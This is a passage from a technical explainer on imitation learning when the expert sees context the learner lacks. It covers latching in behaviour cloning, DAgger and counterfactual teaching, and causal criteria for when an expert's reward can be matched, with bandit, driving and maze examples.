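This repetition is the latching described earlier. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 pulls for each kind of belief, with an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and feedback that is right 75% of the time. When the policy conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms at first and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs.

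Those runs, like the bandit runs of Swamy and colleagues, use exact formulas for the beliefs. To check whether training produces the same behaviour, Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has a memory for past inputs, to clone the expert in the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, with fresh expert data for every update. The network's choices closely followed the formula that conditions on past pulls, whether the history came from the expert or from the network itself.

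### When a wrong arm keeps gaining

Negative feedback can eventually free the clone from a wrong arm, but only if it outweighs the evidence that the clone wrongly draws from its own pulls. Suppose the clone keeps pulling a wrong arm. Each pull multiplies the odds of that arm, relative to any other, by $(K-1)(1-\epsilon_{exp})/\epsilon_{exp}$. Negative feedback multiplies them by $\epsilon_{obs}/(1-\epsilon_{obs})$, and positive feedback by the inverse. The arm is wrong, so the feedback is negative a fraction $1-\epsilon_{obs}$ of the time. Taking logarithms and averaging, the wrong arm keeps gaining if

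$$\ln\frac{(K-1)(1-\epsilon_{exp})}{\epsilon_{exp}} > (1-2\epsilon_{obs})\,\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_{obs}}{\epsilon_{obs}}.$$

The left side is the false evidence from one pull, and the right side is the average genuine evidence from its feedback. In the example they are 3.58 and 0.83. Even if every signal is negative, each pull multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong arm by nine.

A clone sometimes switches arms because it also copies the expert's errors. When it happens to pull the correct arm, both the pull and the feedback count as evidence against the wrong arm it had been pulling. The table gives the feedback error rate below which a clone choosing among five arms can escape from a wrong one, calculated with and without these copied errors.

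| Expert's error rate | Limit if the clone pulls only the wrong arm | Limit if the clone errs as often as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| 0.4 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| 0.6 | 0.179 | 0.273 |

Swamy and colleagues ran both kinds of learner for 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials for each combination of error rates, and found the same pattern. The clone matched the expert over a wider range of feedback errors as the expert became less reliable, and a slight change in either rate could turn success into failure. The boundary is sharp because, according to the formula, a clone of an expert with an error of 0.1 slowly comes to favour a wrong arm less at a feedback error of 0.02 and more at 0.04, and 2,000 pulls are enough for either trend to decide the outcome. The learner with the correct belief matched the expert at every setting except a feedback error of exactly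 0.5, where the feedback contains no information.

With two arms, when the calculation includes slips, a wrong arm keeps gaining whenever $\epsilon_{exp} < \epsilon_{obs}$, provided both are below one half. Vuorio and colleagues report a similar rule for five arms, where the clone matched the expert only if the expert was noisier than the environment. So a careful expert is harder to clone than a careless one here, because his actions reveal more about what he knows.

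### Why a longer history can make cloning worse

In the bandit, a clone without any history pulls each arm a fifth of the time, and a clone that keeps repeating its first random pull does equally badly on average. In other tasks, adding history makes the policy worse because the policy then relies less on a useful clue.

In an invented example, one side, left or right, is correct for a whole episode. The expert knows which side it is and chooses it 95% of the time. From the second step on, a light shows the correct side 80% of the time. A clone that sees only the light and always picks the more likely action follows the light. It agrees with the expert on 77% of the recorded steps and is right 80% of the time when it acts on its own.

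If the clone also sees its previous action, it learns to repeat that action. In the recordings, the expert's previous action predicts his next one 90.5% of the time, and the light is never strong enough evidence to change that prediction. In use, the first action has a 50% chance of being right and the clone then repeats it, so the clone is right throughout half of the episodes and wrong throughout the rest. The extra input raises its accuracy on the recordings from 77% to 90.5% but lowers its performance in use from 80% to 50%. Testing it on more recordings from the same expert would not reveal the problem.

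On-policy training fixes this by changing the histories the clone learns from. When the clone chooses its first action by coin flip, the expert's answer at the next step matches that action only half the time, but still matches the light 77% of the time. A policy trained on those answers follows the light. Its previous action then reflects the previous light, and training weights that action by how much the previous light helps predict the expert's answer.

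The general argument uses the same cancellation as the two boxes. In the learner's own runs, the probability of a context together with a history is

$$p(c) \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,P(o_i \mid a_i, c).$$

The learner's rule $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends only on the history, so it is the same for every $c$ and cancels, leaving $p_{\text{on}}$. If the program averages the expert's answers over all runs that share a history, it gets the policy with the correct belief without calculating that belief.

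Comparing the clone's trajectories with the expert's can also reveal latching, without querying the expert. In the five-armed example, the clone starts about one in 44 episodes with five pulls of arm 1 that all receive negative feedback. The expert does so in about one in 26,000, almost only when arm 1 is correct and the feedback is unlucky. A method that penalises differences between the learner's and the expert's trajectories therefore discourages such runs.

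DML-IL, Shao and colleagues' method for removing correlated noise, does not solve this problem. It learns from a history that includes the expert's past actions, so even with the noise gone, the policy can still treat its own actions as if they were the expert's.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues base a training procedure on the distinction between conditioning and intervening. The procedure draws a task at random and shows its hidden parameter to the expert but not to the learner. At each step, the learner outputs probabilities for the expert's next action and samples its own action from them. The environment responds to the sampled action, which also enters the learner's memory. The expert then reveals the action he would have taken, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave that action. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual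 teaching* because the expert's answer is an action that was not carried out.

The learner also predicts the next observation, and the loss compares that prediction with the actual observation. This is called *factual teaching*. Observations come from the environment, so they are real evidence about the task, and the learner should condition on them.

The program discards the expert's answer after computing the loss, so the history contains only the learner's own actions. It also stops the loss gradient from passing through the sampled action. With a flexible enough model, training then converges to the expert's action probabilities given $do(a_1), \ldots, do(a_t)$ and the observations. The learner needs no label marking its actions as interventions, because they are interventions in every history it trains on. This is harder to arrange for an interactive language model, because the same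 word can come from the user or the model and would need different treatment in each case.

In counterfactual teaching, the expert answers questions about situations that the learner reached. DAgger uses the same approach to limit compounding errors, and its advantage over cloning for that purpose shrinks as the learner gets closer to predicting the expert exactly. But Ortega and colleagues point out that when context is hidden from the learner, cloning stays biased however much data the learner has.

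DAgger also keeps the original demonstrations in its training data, and in those the expert's past actions are evidence of the context. In the five-armed example, a policy fitted to equal numbers of expert and learner episodes pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.23 after one pull of arm 1 and negative feedback. The clone's probability was 0.63, and the correct one is 0.08. With eight learner episodes for every expert episode, the fitted policy's probability falls to 0.10. The bias shrinks as learner episodes accumulate, whereas counterfactual teaching never introduces it.

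### Guarantees for long episodes

No method can match the expert from the first step, because the learner has to find out what the expert already knows. Swamy and colleagues therefore study what happens as episodes get longer. They define the *average imitation gap* as the expert's expected reward per step minus the learner's, and call a policy *asymptotically value-equivalent* if this gap goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

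Two conditions make this possible. The history must eventually reveal what matters about the context, and the set of policies under consideration must contain one whose errors shrink to zero. Together these make a problem *asymptotically realizable*. If $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ is the learner's error at step $t$, measured against the expert's answers on the learner's own histories, then the gap is at most

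$$H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains in the long run. The constant $H$ limits the total cost to an expert of recovering from any single mistake. For methods that compare trajectories, the bound is the long-run difference in reward between the two sets, with no factor of $H$.

In both cases early errors drop out of the average. The bound for cloning is the sum of the errors at every step, measured on the expert's histories, plus a term for the information those histories lack. That sum counts early errors in full and may be infinite even if the error per step shrinks to zero.

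Swamy and colleagues prove that the bandit qualifies, assuming the learner sometimes pulls an arm it did not choose. Without this assumption, the learner might stop testing an arm after a few unlucky results. A wrong pull wastes only that pull, so $H$ is small. But if a mistake can end the episode, $H$ grows with the episode's length, and the guarantee for methods that ask the expert becomes vacuous.

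They also give a lower bound for cloning, using a walk along a cliff edge. At step $t$ the learner steps off with probability $1/(t+1)$, and after the fall it earns nothing. Its error on the expert's path goes to zero, but it almost certainly falls eventually. The printed proof adds the fall probabilities as if the learner could fall more than once, so the calculated gap grows without limit, although rewards are bounded. The exact calculation still gives a large gap: the learner has a $1/(t+1)$ chance of being on the path after $t$ steps, so in a run of 1,000 steps it stays up for only about 6.5 steps on average.

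### HalfCheetah and Ant with a hidden target speed

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on harder tasks with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which were rewarded for running at a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The experts were programs that saw the target. In HalfCheetah, the learner saw only whether it was running above or below the target. In Ant, the target was hidden from the learner for 200 steps and then appeared. They compared cloning and DAgger, giving each method either the current state alone or the last five states and four actions.

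Over four runs per method, adding history lowered the reward of cloned policies in both tasks. DAgger's reward did not drop sharply, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better on its own runs. In Ant, every method's error fell when the target appeared, and DAgger's fell the most.

The comparison between cloning and DAgger is somewhat uneven because DAgger trained on roughly eight to ten times as many labelled trajectories. Both started with 25 demonstrations and used about the same amount of computation, but DAgger added nine rounds of 20 or 25 runs labelled with the expert's answers. This difference can't explain why history hurt cloning, since the clones with and without history had the same demonstrations.

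Vuorio and colleagues generated new expert trajectories throughout training, so a shortage of data cannot explain their results. They hid from the learner the target speed in HalfCheetah, the goal position in Ant, and which of two controls fired which engine in LunarLander. Cloning with a recurrent network did much worse than an otherwise identical learner that was told the hidden information. DAgger quickly approached the informed learner's performance in all three tasks.

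Their results for GAIL, a well-known method that compares trajectories, were much less favourable. GAIL beat cloning in LunarLander but did worse than cloning in HalfCheetah and Ant. It also failed to match the expert's behaviour in the bandit, where the expert acts partly at random, because a policy with no randomness can always maximise the reward that GAIL constructs. The theory guarantees success if training brings the difference between trajectories close to zero, which did not happen here.

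In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose what to hide and how much the remaining observations revealed about it. The results confirm that latching occurs in trained networks under those conditions, but they do not show how often human experts create such conditions.

### Is on-policy training necessary?

Swamy and colleagues write that interaction with the environment is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and latching. Swamy repeats the phrase in his own article and adds that the claim holds under certain identifiability conditions. The lower bound shows that cloning fails on some problems, but the cliff problem in the proof has no hidden context, so the bound does not establish that interaction is necessary for problems with hidden context in general. In the same paper's bandit experiments, cloning from the history matches the expert in many settings.

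Cloning can succeed when the learner's histories are common enough in the expert's data. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, measure this with a density ratio, the number of times more often the learner reaches a state than the expert does. If the ratio is never above $C$, the clone's extra cost over $T$ steps is at most

$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon),$$

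where $\epsilon$ is its error rate on the expert's states and $u$ limits the cost of one wrong action followed by expert behaviour. With a small $C$, the cost grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for DAgger. If the clone makes errors only in the first few steps, $\epsilon$ itself shrinks as $1/T$, and the total cost stays constant.

For a policy that uses history, the relevant state is the whole history, and the ratio can become enormous. The series of five failed pulls has a ratio of about 600, and each further failure multiplies it by about four. When an expert makes more mistakes, the recordings look more like a confused learner's, which lowers the ratio. Swamy and colleagues give the same explanation for why cloning did better with error-prone experts.

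Spencer and colleagues suspect that the ratio is finite in many real applications, and propose using recorded demonstrations and a simulator to correct for the mismatch. Their method still needs on-policy runs, but no queries to the expert. They conclude that repeated access to the expert is unavoidable if the learner can't represent the expert's policy and also reaches states that the expert never visits.

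Offline methods other than cloning are another exception. Ortega and colleagues left this case open in 2021 and explained why it is hard. When the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that contains the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden context in that recording may be different. They concluded that more data wouldn't solve this without assumptions about the context.

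Vuorio and colleagues supply such assumptions. They assume that the context is fixed within each recording, and that each recording is infinitely long and contains every action in every state infinitely often. The program can then estimate from each recording how the environment responds and what the expert does. When it acts, it compares the responses to its own actions with those in the recordings, and imitates the experts from the matching recordings. In the bandit, it would look for recordings in which the same arm tends to give positive feedback. The program never counts its own choices as evidence, and it needs no interaction during training. The proof therefore contradicts the general claim that such interaction is necessary, although no real dataset has recordings like these.

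### When finding out is slow or costly

Training on the learner's own runs is not always enough either. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with several doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 and opens with a code that the learner can find by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give $-2$, and the door that gives 2 changes from episode to episode. An expert who knows which door that is always goes straight to it and never enters the code. With four doors, an imitator picks one of the other three at random and earns $-2/3$ on average, while a learner that ignored the expert and found the code would earn 1.

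DAgger would not help, because the expert's answer at the start is always to open the good door. The learner finds out which door that was only after choosing, so it cannot infer the context in time, as DAgger requires. The learner's belief is correct here, but the learner goes wrong by averaging the actions of an expert who had no need to be cautious.

Their second example satisfies both conditions but shows how slow the learning can be. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The expert knows which end has the goal and walks there. The best plan for an agent that doesn't know is to walk to either end and turn back if the goal isn't there. An imitator with the correct belief instead steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. With ten steps to each end and a view of one step, seeing an end takes 81 steps on average,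 compared with nine for walking straight.

A clone that latches would reach an end faster, since it would continue in the direction of its first random step. But if it reached the wrong end, the demonstrations would not show it how to turn back. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) attributes this problem to the fact that an expert who already knows the context never demonstrates how to look for it.

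Both papers add information that the demonstrations lack. Weihs and colleagues train the learner by imitation where it can reproduce the expert's choice, and with rewards where it cannot. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* uses prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring, so that the learner can decide whether to search for the context or copy the expert.

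## When the expert's behaviour can be recovered

A driver reacts to a horn. A car without a microphone may still match his reaction if its cameras show what prompted the honk. To tell when a missing input matters, an engineer has to know what influences what, and the recordings alone don't show this.

A *causal diagram* has a node for each variable, recorded or hidden, and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. A two-headed arrow stands for a hidden factor that influences both of the variables it joins. The diagram doesn't specify the strength or form of each influence, so its main assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct influence on another.

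Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use such diagrams to define success. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ a reward that the recordings omit. The expert's reward is *imitable* if there is a fixed procedure for computing a policy $\pi$ from the recordings such that

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every model that fits the diagram, whatever recordings that model produces. The left side describes the rewards when the learner's policy chooses the action, and the right side the expert's rewards. The definition asks for the expert's results and not for his individual decisions, so an imitator may choose differently on a given occasion and still do equally well overall.

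### Closing the paths between action and result

In the recordings, an action $X$ and its result $Y$ may be correlated because the action caused the result or because something else influenced both. Deleting the arrows that leave $X$ removes the first kind of connection. Any path that still joins $X$ to $Y$, whichever way its arrows point, is a possible source of error.

Whether such a path is open or closed depends on the variables along it. If a variable $B$ passes an influence on ($A \to B \to C$) or is a common cause ($A \leftarrow B \to C$), the path is open, and conditioning on $B$ closes it. If both arrows point into $B$ ($A \to B \leftarrow C$), $B$ is a *collider*, and the path is closed unless we condition on $B$ or on something $B$ influences. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a fixed timer are independent, but someone who sees a wet pavement and learns that it hasn't rained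 can infer that the sprinkler ran.

A set $Z$ of recorded variables satisfies the *π-backdoor criterion* if the policy may use all of them and conditioning on them closes every remaining path. In symbols,

$$Z \subseteq Pa(\Pi) \quad\text{and}\quad (Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid Z)_{G_{\underline{X}}},$$

where $Pa(\Pi)$ contains the inputs available to the policy, none of which the action can influence, $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means independence, and $G_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram without the arrows out of $X$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's reward is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The learner then clones the expert from those variables alone, using $\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$. This works because

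$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{x,z} P(y \mid do(x), z)\,\pi(x \mid z)\,P(z) = \sum_{x,z} P(y \mid x, z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(z) = P(y).$$

The criterion allows $x$ to replace $do(x)$ in the second step. The learner can match the expert's reward without observing it, because it does not need to know $P(y \mid x, z)$, only that this distribution is the same whether the expert or the learner acts. If the learner observes everything the expert acted on, and no other hidden factor influences the action, the expert's own inputs satisfy the criterion and ordinary cloning is justified.

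### The tail light and the horn

Zhang and colleagues apply the criterion to highway traffic filmed by drones. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, $Z$, but not the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the driver also uses. In their simplest version every variable is 0 or 1, and $Z$ and $L$ are independent and equally likely to take either value. The driver accelerates only when $Z$ and $L$ match, and the reward is 1 for following this rule and 0 otherwise.

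The driver always earns 1. In the footage he accelerates half the time whatever $Z$ is, so a clone accelerates at random and earns 0.5. In the diagram, the path $X \leftarrow L \to Y$ stays open because $L$ is hidden. If the light influenced the driver but had no other effect on the reward, $Z$ would satisfy the criterion, and the clone would still ignore the light but lose no reward by doing so.

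*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the horn example. Three variables, $F$, $B$ and $S$, describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds when an odd number of them equal 1. The driver acts when he hears it, and the reward is 1 when the action matches the horn. A car with all three views can compute when the horn sounds and get a reward of 1 without hearing it.

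Without the side camera, $S$ is a coin flip whatever the other views show. For any $f$, $b$ and action $x$, exactly one of the two values of $S$ makes $x$ correct, so

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f, b, do(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Every possible imitator therefore earns 0.5, while the expert earns 1. Neither more recordings nor on-policy training would help, because no rule based on $F$ and $B$ does better.

### A good predictor that the learner should ignore

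Some recorded variables that help the learner predict the expert are colliders, and using them can make the imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues extend the highway example by recording $W$, the braking of a car in the next lane. Both drivers respond to the hidden tail light, so $W$ helps to predict $X$. The weather influences both $W$ and the reward, which creates the path $X \leftarrow L \to W \leftarrow \text{weather} \to Y$. In this version the light has no other effect on the reward, and the path is closed unless the learner uses $W$. Zhang and colleagues compared the imitator's reward distribution with the expert's by adding up the absolute differences in probability. The total was 0.0018 for a policy that used only $Z$ and 0.2937 for one that also used $W$.

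*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* includes an example small enough to calculate exactly. Two routes lead to a goal. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and the sheltered one succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows 25% of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. Nobody can observe the wind, so the expert has no reason to prefer either route. He takes the one he is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The imitator can't sense which way it is facing, but it has a compass that is correct in calm weather and reversed in wind.

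Following the compass correctly predicts 75% of the expert's choices, compared with 67% for always guessing the sheltered route. But the compass indicates the exposed route both when the imitator faces that route in calm weather and when the imitator faces the other route in wind. As a result, the wind is blowing 40% of the time when the compass indicates the exposed route, compared with 25% overall. An imitator that follows the compass therefore takes the exposed route in worse weather than the expert did, even though it predicts his choices more accurately.

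| Policy | Success when wind blows 1/4 of the time | Success when wind blows 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Copies the expert's mix of routes, ignoring the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Always takes the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Copies the expert's mix for each compass reading | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

Common corrections for covariate shift don't help here. Many of them give some recorded situations more weight than others during training, but following the compass remains the best single prediction of the expert's choice for each compass reading, whatever its weight. The researchers prove that a class of such methods returns the compass-following policy.

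### Several actions in a row

When there is more than one action, the inputs that suit one action depend on how the learner chooses the others. Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two lanes is closed ahead and sets his indicator towards the open one. He then passes a sign that shows the closure, and steers the way his indicator points. This example is invented, but its structure comes from a diagram by Kumor and colleagues.

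A learner without a radio has to set its indicator at random. In the recordings, the indicator and the sign both predict the steering perfectly. If the learner steers by the indicator, it ends up in the closed lane half the time. If it steers by the sign, it always takes the open lane, and setting the indicator wrongly does no harm, assuming the indicator has no other effect on the result. The learner should therefore steer by the sign, even though the expert steered by the indicator. If the sign came after the lane change, no policy could choose the open lane more than half the time.

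The *sequential π-backdoor criterion* covers such cases by working backwards from the last action. Before testing an action, the engineer redraws the diagram so that every later action depends on the learner's inputs instead of the expert's. An action passes if, in the redrawn diagram, it meets the single-step criterion or no longer affects the result.

Formally, each action $X_i$ needs a set $Z_i$ of recorded variables that come before it. Let $G'_i$ be the diagram after removing the arrows into all later actions $X_j$ and adding arrows from $Z_j$ to $X_j$. For every $i$, one of two conditions has to hold:

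$$(X_i \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid Z_i)_{(G'_i)_{\underline{X_i}}} \quad\text{or}\quad X_i \notin An(Y)_{G'_i},$$

where $An(Y)$ contains $Y$ and the variables from which arrows lead to it, directly or through others. The driver's indicator meets the second condition, because once the learner steers by the sign, nothing leads from the indicator to the result. Kumor and colleagues prove that the expert's reward is imitable if and only if suitable sets exist, and that cloning each action from its own set then matches it. Their algorithm finds the sets in polynomial time, so nobody has to try every combination.

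They also show why the redrawing is necessary. Two hidden coins, $U_1$ and $U_2$, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expert's first action copies $U_1$. A recorded variable $Z$ is then 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise, and his second action copies $Z$. The reward is 1 if his two actions differ when $U_2 = 1$ or agree when $U_2 = 0$, so he always earns it. In the recordings, his first action and $Z$ together reveal $U_2$. The learner's first action is only a guess, so $Z$ gives it no information about $U_2$, and it earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. A clone that treats its own first action as evidence of $U_1$ makes the same mistake as the latching clone in the bandit. An older criterion, designed for estimating the effects of a sequence of actions, does not detect the problem.

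These examples are worst cases, because one missing bit leaves the learner guessing the right action at random. "Not imitable" means that the learner cannot match the expert in some model that fits the diagram, but it may do much better in the real environment. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four small diagrams and compared ways of choosing the inputs. Cloning from every recorded variable gave biased results on three diagrams, and so did cloning from only the recorded variables that the expert used. But the average gap between the expert's reward and the clone's was never more than 0.27%, even on the diagram that is not imitable. With the criterion's inputs, the gap was about 0.04%, which is sampling error.

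### Using the expert's recorded results

When the criterion fails, no single recipe works for every model that fits the diagram. The recordings may still rule out the models that would cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an action influences a variable $W$, $W$ influences the result, and a hidden factor influences both the action and the result. If the recordings include all three visible variables, a standard formula gives the effect of each action:

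$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(w \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid w, x')\,P(x').$$

The formula combines the effect of the action on $W$ with the effect of $W$ on the result, and the inner sum removes the hidden factor's influence. In the paper's example, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, as does a learner who always chooses action 0. Always choosing action 1 succeeds 18% of the time. The learner can therefore match the expert's success rate by always choosing action 0, even though the expert chose action 1 in 18% of cases.

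If the reward itself is missing, the learner can match a *surrogate*, a recorded variable that captures all of the action's influence on the reward. In driving, this might be the gap to the car in front, if the action mattered only by changing that gap. Suppose there are two actions, and the surrogate either occurs or doesn't. If it occurs with probability $p$ in the expert's recordings, $p_0$ under action 0 and $p_1$ under action 1, the learner should choose action 1 with probability

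$$\pi(1) = \frac{p - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

The paper's solution mistakenly gives this value to action 0. If the value is not between 0 and 1, no mixture of the two actions matches the expert.

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with images of handwritten digits in place of $W$. Its distribution of rewards differed from the expert's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for a policy that copied how often the expert took each action.

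### Inferring the context from its effects

Another option is to estimate the hidden context. Vuorio and colleagues do this with a method that lets the learner act in the environment during training and needs no answers from the expert. In their icy-road example, the learner can infer ice from how the car responds to the brakes, but not from its own speed.

The method trains three networks. An inference model $q(\hat\theta \mid \tau_{:t})$ estimates the context $\hat\theta$ from the run up to step $t$. A second network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the estimated context. The third network, a policy, chooses an action based on the current state and the estimated context.

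The program trains the first two networks on runs in which the learner chose the actions. At each step it maximises

$$E\big[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \hat\theta)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(\hat\theta \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(\hat\theta \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

The first term rewards estimates that help predict what the environment does next. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises changes in the estimate between steps. This is *variational inference*, which trains a network to approximate the belief about the context instead of calculating it exactly. Because the learner chose its actions without knowing the context, the inference model learns to rely on how the environment responds.

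The program then applies the inference model to the recordings of the expert and trains the policy to predict the expert's actions from the state and the estimated context. On the icy road, the model would detect ice in a recording from how the car slid, and the policy would learn that drivers go slowly when there is ice. While driving, the car updates its estimate of the context at every step and acts on the latest one.

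In the earlier bandit, the trained policy closely matched the policy with the correct belief, but training took more iterations than cloning did. In the three harder tasks, where the researchers hid the controls, target speed or goal, the trained policy clearly beat cloning. It matched DAgger in two of them and came close in the third. Vuorio and colleagues note that the robot in the Ant task may set off in the wrong direction, and that an expert's answers are especially useful for recovering after doing so.

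The method assumes that the context stays the same throughout a run. Vuorio and colleagues concede that this fits driving poorly, because conditions can change from one stretch of road to the next. The context also has to affect what the learner observes. A car can infer ice once it starts to skid, but the driver, who had seen the forecast, could slow down beforehand.

In the harder tests, the researchers trained the policy with the estimate available at each step instead of the one from the end of the recording, because it worked better. This choice may bring back some of the original error. Early in a run the estimate is still vague, so the recorded speed contains information about the ice that the estimate lacks, and the policy can learn to rely on speed again.

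### Policies for every model that fits the data

If the learner can neither match a surrogate nor infer the context, it can look for a policy that performs acceptably in every model consistent with the recordings. This is *partial identification*, in which the data narrow an action's effect to a range rather than a single value.

Suppose that 80% of recorded drivers drove straight through a junction, 20% waited, and all of them did well. Going was then the right choice on the 80% of occasions when drivers went, and on anywhere from none to all of the other 20%. A policy of always going therefore has a success rate between 0.80 and 1, and a policy of always waiting has one between 0.20 and 1. A clone that goes at random on 80% of occasions is guaranteed a success rate of only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

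By this standard, the most robust policy is always to go, even though the 20% who waited may have seen a pedestrian. The worst-case guarantee applies to the average result and doesn't account for how bad a failure is. If the engineer also assumes that waiting is always safe, the most robust policy is never to go. These figures are invented, but they show that the most robust policy depends on how the engineer defines success as well as on the recordings.

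Ruan, Zhang and colleagues developed a method of this kind for imitation in 2024. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, it can let an imitator outperform the expert.

### Mazes with wind and tremors

The backdoor criteria become hard to apply when a robot acts a thousand times in one run. The number of inputs that the exact method selects grows with every step, and for a run of 2,000 steps the calculation alone took more than four hours. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* instead uses a sliding window, applying the sequential criterion to a short diagram of $k + 1$ steps and reusing the resulting pattern of inputs throughout the run. This calculation takes a few seconds.

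The researchers prove that this is correct if the influences are the same at every step and nothing older than $k$ steps matters, even through a chain of hidden common causes. The second condition can fail even when each arrow spans at most $k$ steps, because conditioning on colliders can open a path that runs through several short arrows and reaches back beyond the window.

They tested the approach in simulated mazes. In one pair of mazes, a four-legged robot walks through wind. The expert senses which way its body is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the other pair, a humanoid walks through earth tremors. The expert senses its own velocity, and the imitator instead has a vibration sensor that the tremors disturb. The causal methods leave out the disturbed sensor, while the ordinary methods use it.

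The researchers combined these inputs with four learning methods, two of which were new in this setting. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's own, then trains by reinforcement learning. Causal IQ-Learn estimates each action's long-term value so that the estimates imply a reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

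| Maze | Steps in a successful expert run | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 301 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged, large | 648 | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 976 | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 1,463 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

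In the first three mazes, causal cloning fell further behind the expert as the runs got longer, because its errors compounded. Causal GAIL got worse faster, because it had to get through most of a maze on its own before it could learn about the later parts. The new methods declined less, but they also trained on up to two million steps in the simulator. Only cloning trained on the recordings alone. In the largest maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and with only 100 test runs per learned policy, the differences there mean little.

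The ordinary methods scored zero because the researchers changed the wind between training and testing, so the compass was wrong in new ways. When the wind behaved as it had for the expert, the ordinary versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn scored about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better. The strength of the disturbance also mattered. When the researchers reduced it to 15% of the default in the medium four-legged maze, all three ordinary versions reached the goal about 80% of the time, close to the causal versions. At 50%, ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn never reached it.

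The researchers also gave the causal methods the correct diagram. They acknowledge that the proof still does not fully cover these mazes, because hiding the robot's orientation breaks the condition for exact imitation. They argue that the remaining sensors contain enough information for a good approximation, and the success rates in the four-legged mazes support this argument.

### Where the diagram comes from

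The compass in the four-legged mazes is a separate, labelled reading, and the researchers wrote the equations for how it is disturbed. Camera images and text have no such labels, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw a reliable diagram for them.

Kumor and colleagues list the need for a diagram as a limitation of their method, but call it "a fundamental requirement", because an agent facing hidden variables must get additional knowledge from somewhere. The lane example supports them, since the indicator and the sign predict the driver's steering equally well, and no amount of data on his steering can show which the learner should use. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* adds that the alternatives replace the diagram with other assumptions. Instruments typically require additive or short-lived noise, and inferring the context offline requires an environment that keeps returning to the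 same situations. These replies show that the learner needs some assumption, but not that anyone can justify a particular diagram for a video or a web page.

If the expert is not imitable on a simple diagram, he is not imitable on any diagram that adds arrows to it, because adding an arrow allows more models and rules none out. An engineer may know only that an author was looking at a photograph, and that the photograph influenced both the words and whether they were correct. That is enough to establish that no policy based on the text alone is sure to match the author. A finding that the expert is imitable is much harder to trust, because it assumes that every missing arrow reflects a real absence of influence, and one overlooked influence can overturn it.

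Images pose a further problem when the learner has to ignore part of them. Zhang and colleagues treated each digit image as a single variable, which works if the learner may use the whole image. If a camera image includes a misleading compass, the learner has to find the compass in the pixels before it can ignore it, and a diagram with one node for the image doesn't help with that. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* leaves pixel-level confounding to future work.

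Both Zhang and colleagues and Kumor and colleagues used drone footage of real traffic on German motorways. But Kumor and colleagues altered the data to fit a diagram they had already chosen, so their test does not show whether anyone could work out the right diagram from the traffic itself.

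## What drivers and simulator experts know that the car does not

An engineer without a full diagram of traffic can still take one unseen cause at a time and ask whether the car's sensors will reveal it soon enough, whether someone has to supply it, or whether the car can drive well without it. A driver's destination is the clearest example of a cause that someone has to supply, because nothing on the road reveals it.

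### A junction with no recorded destination

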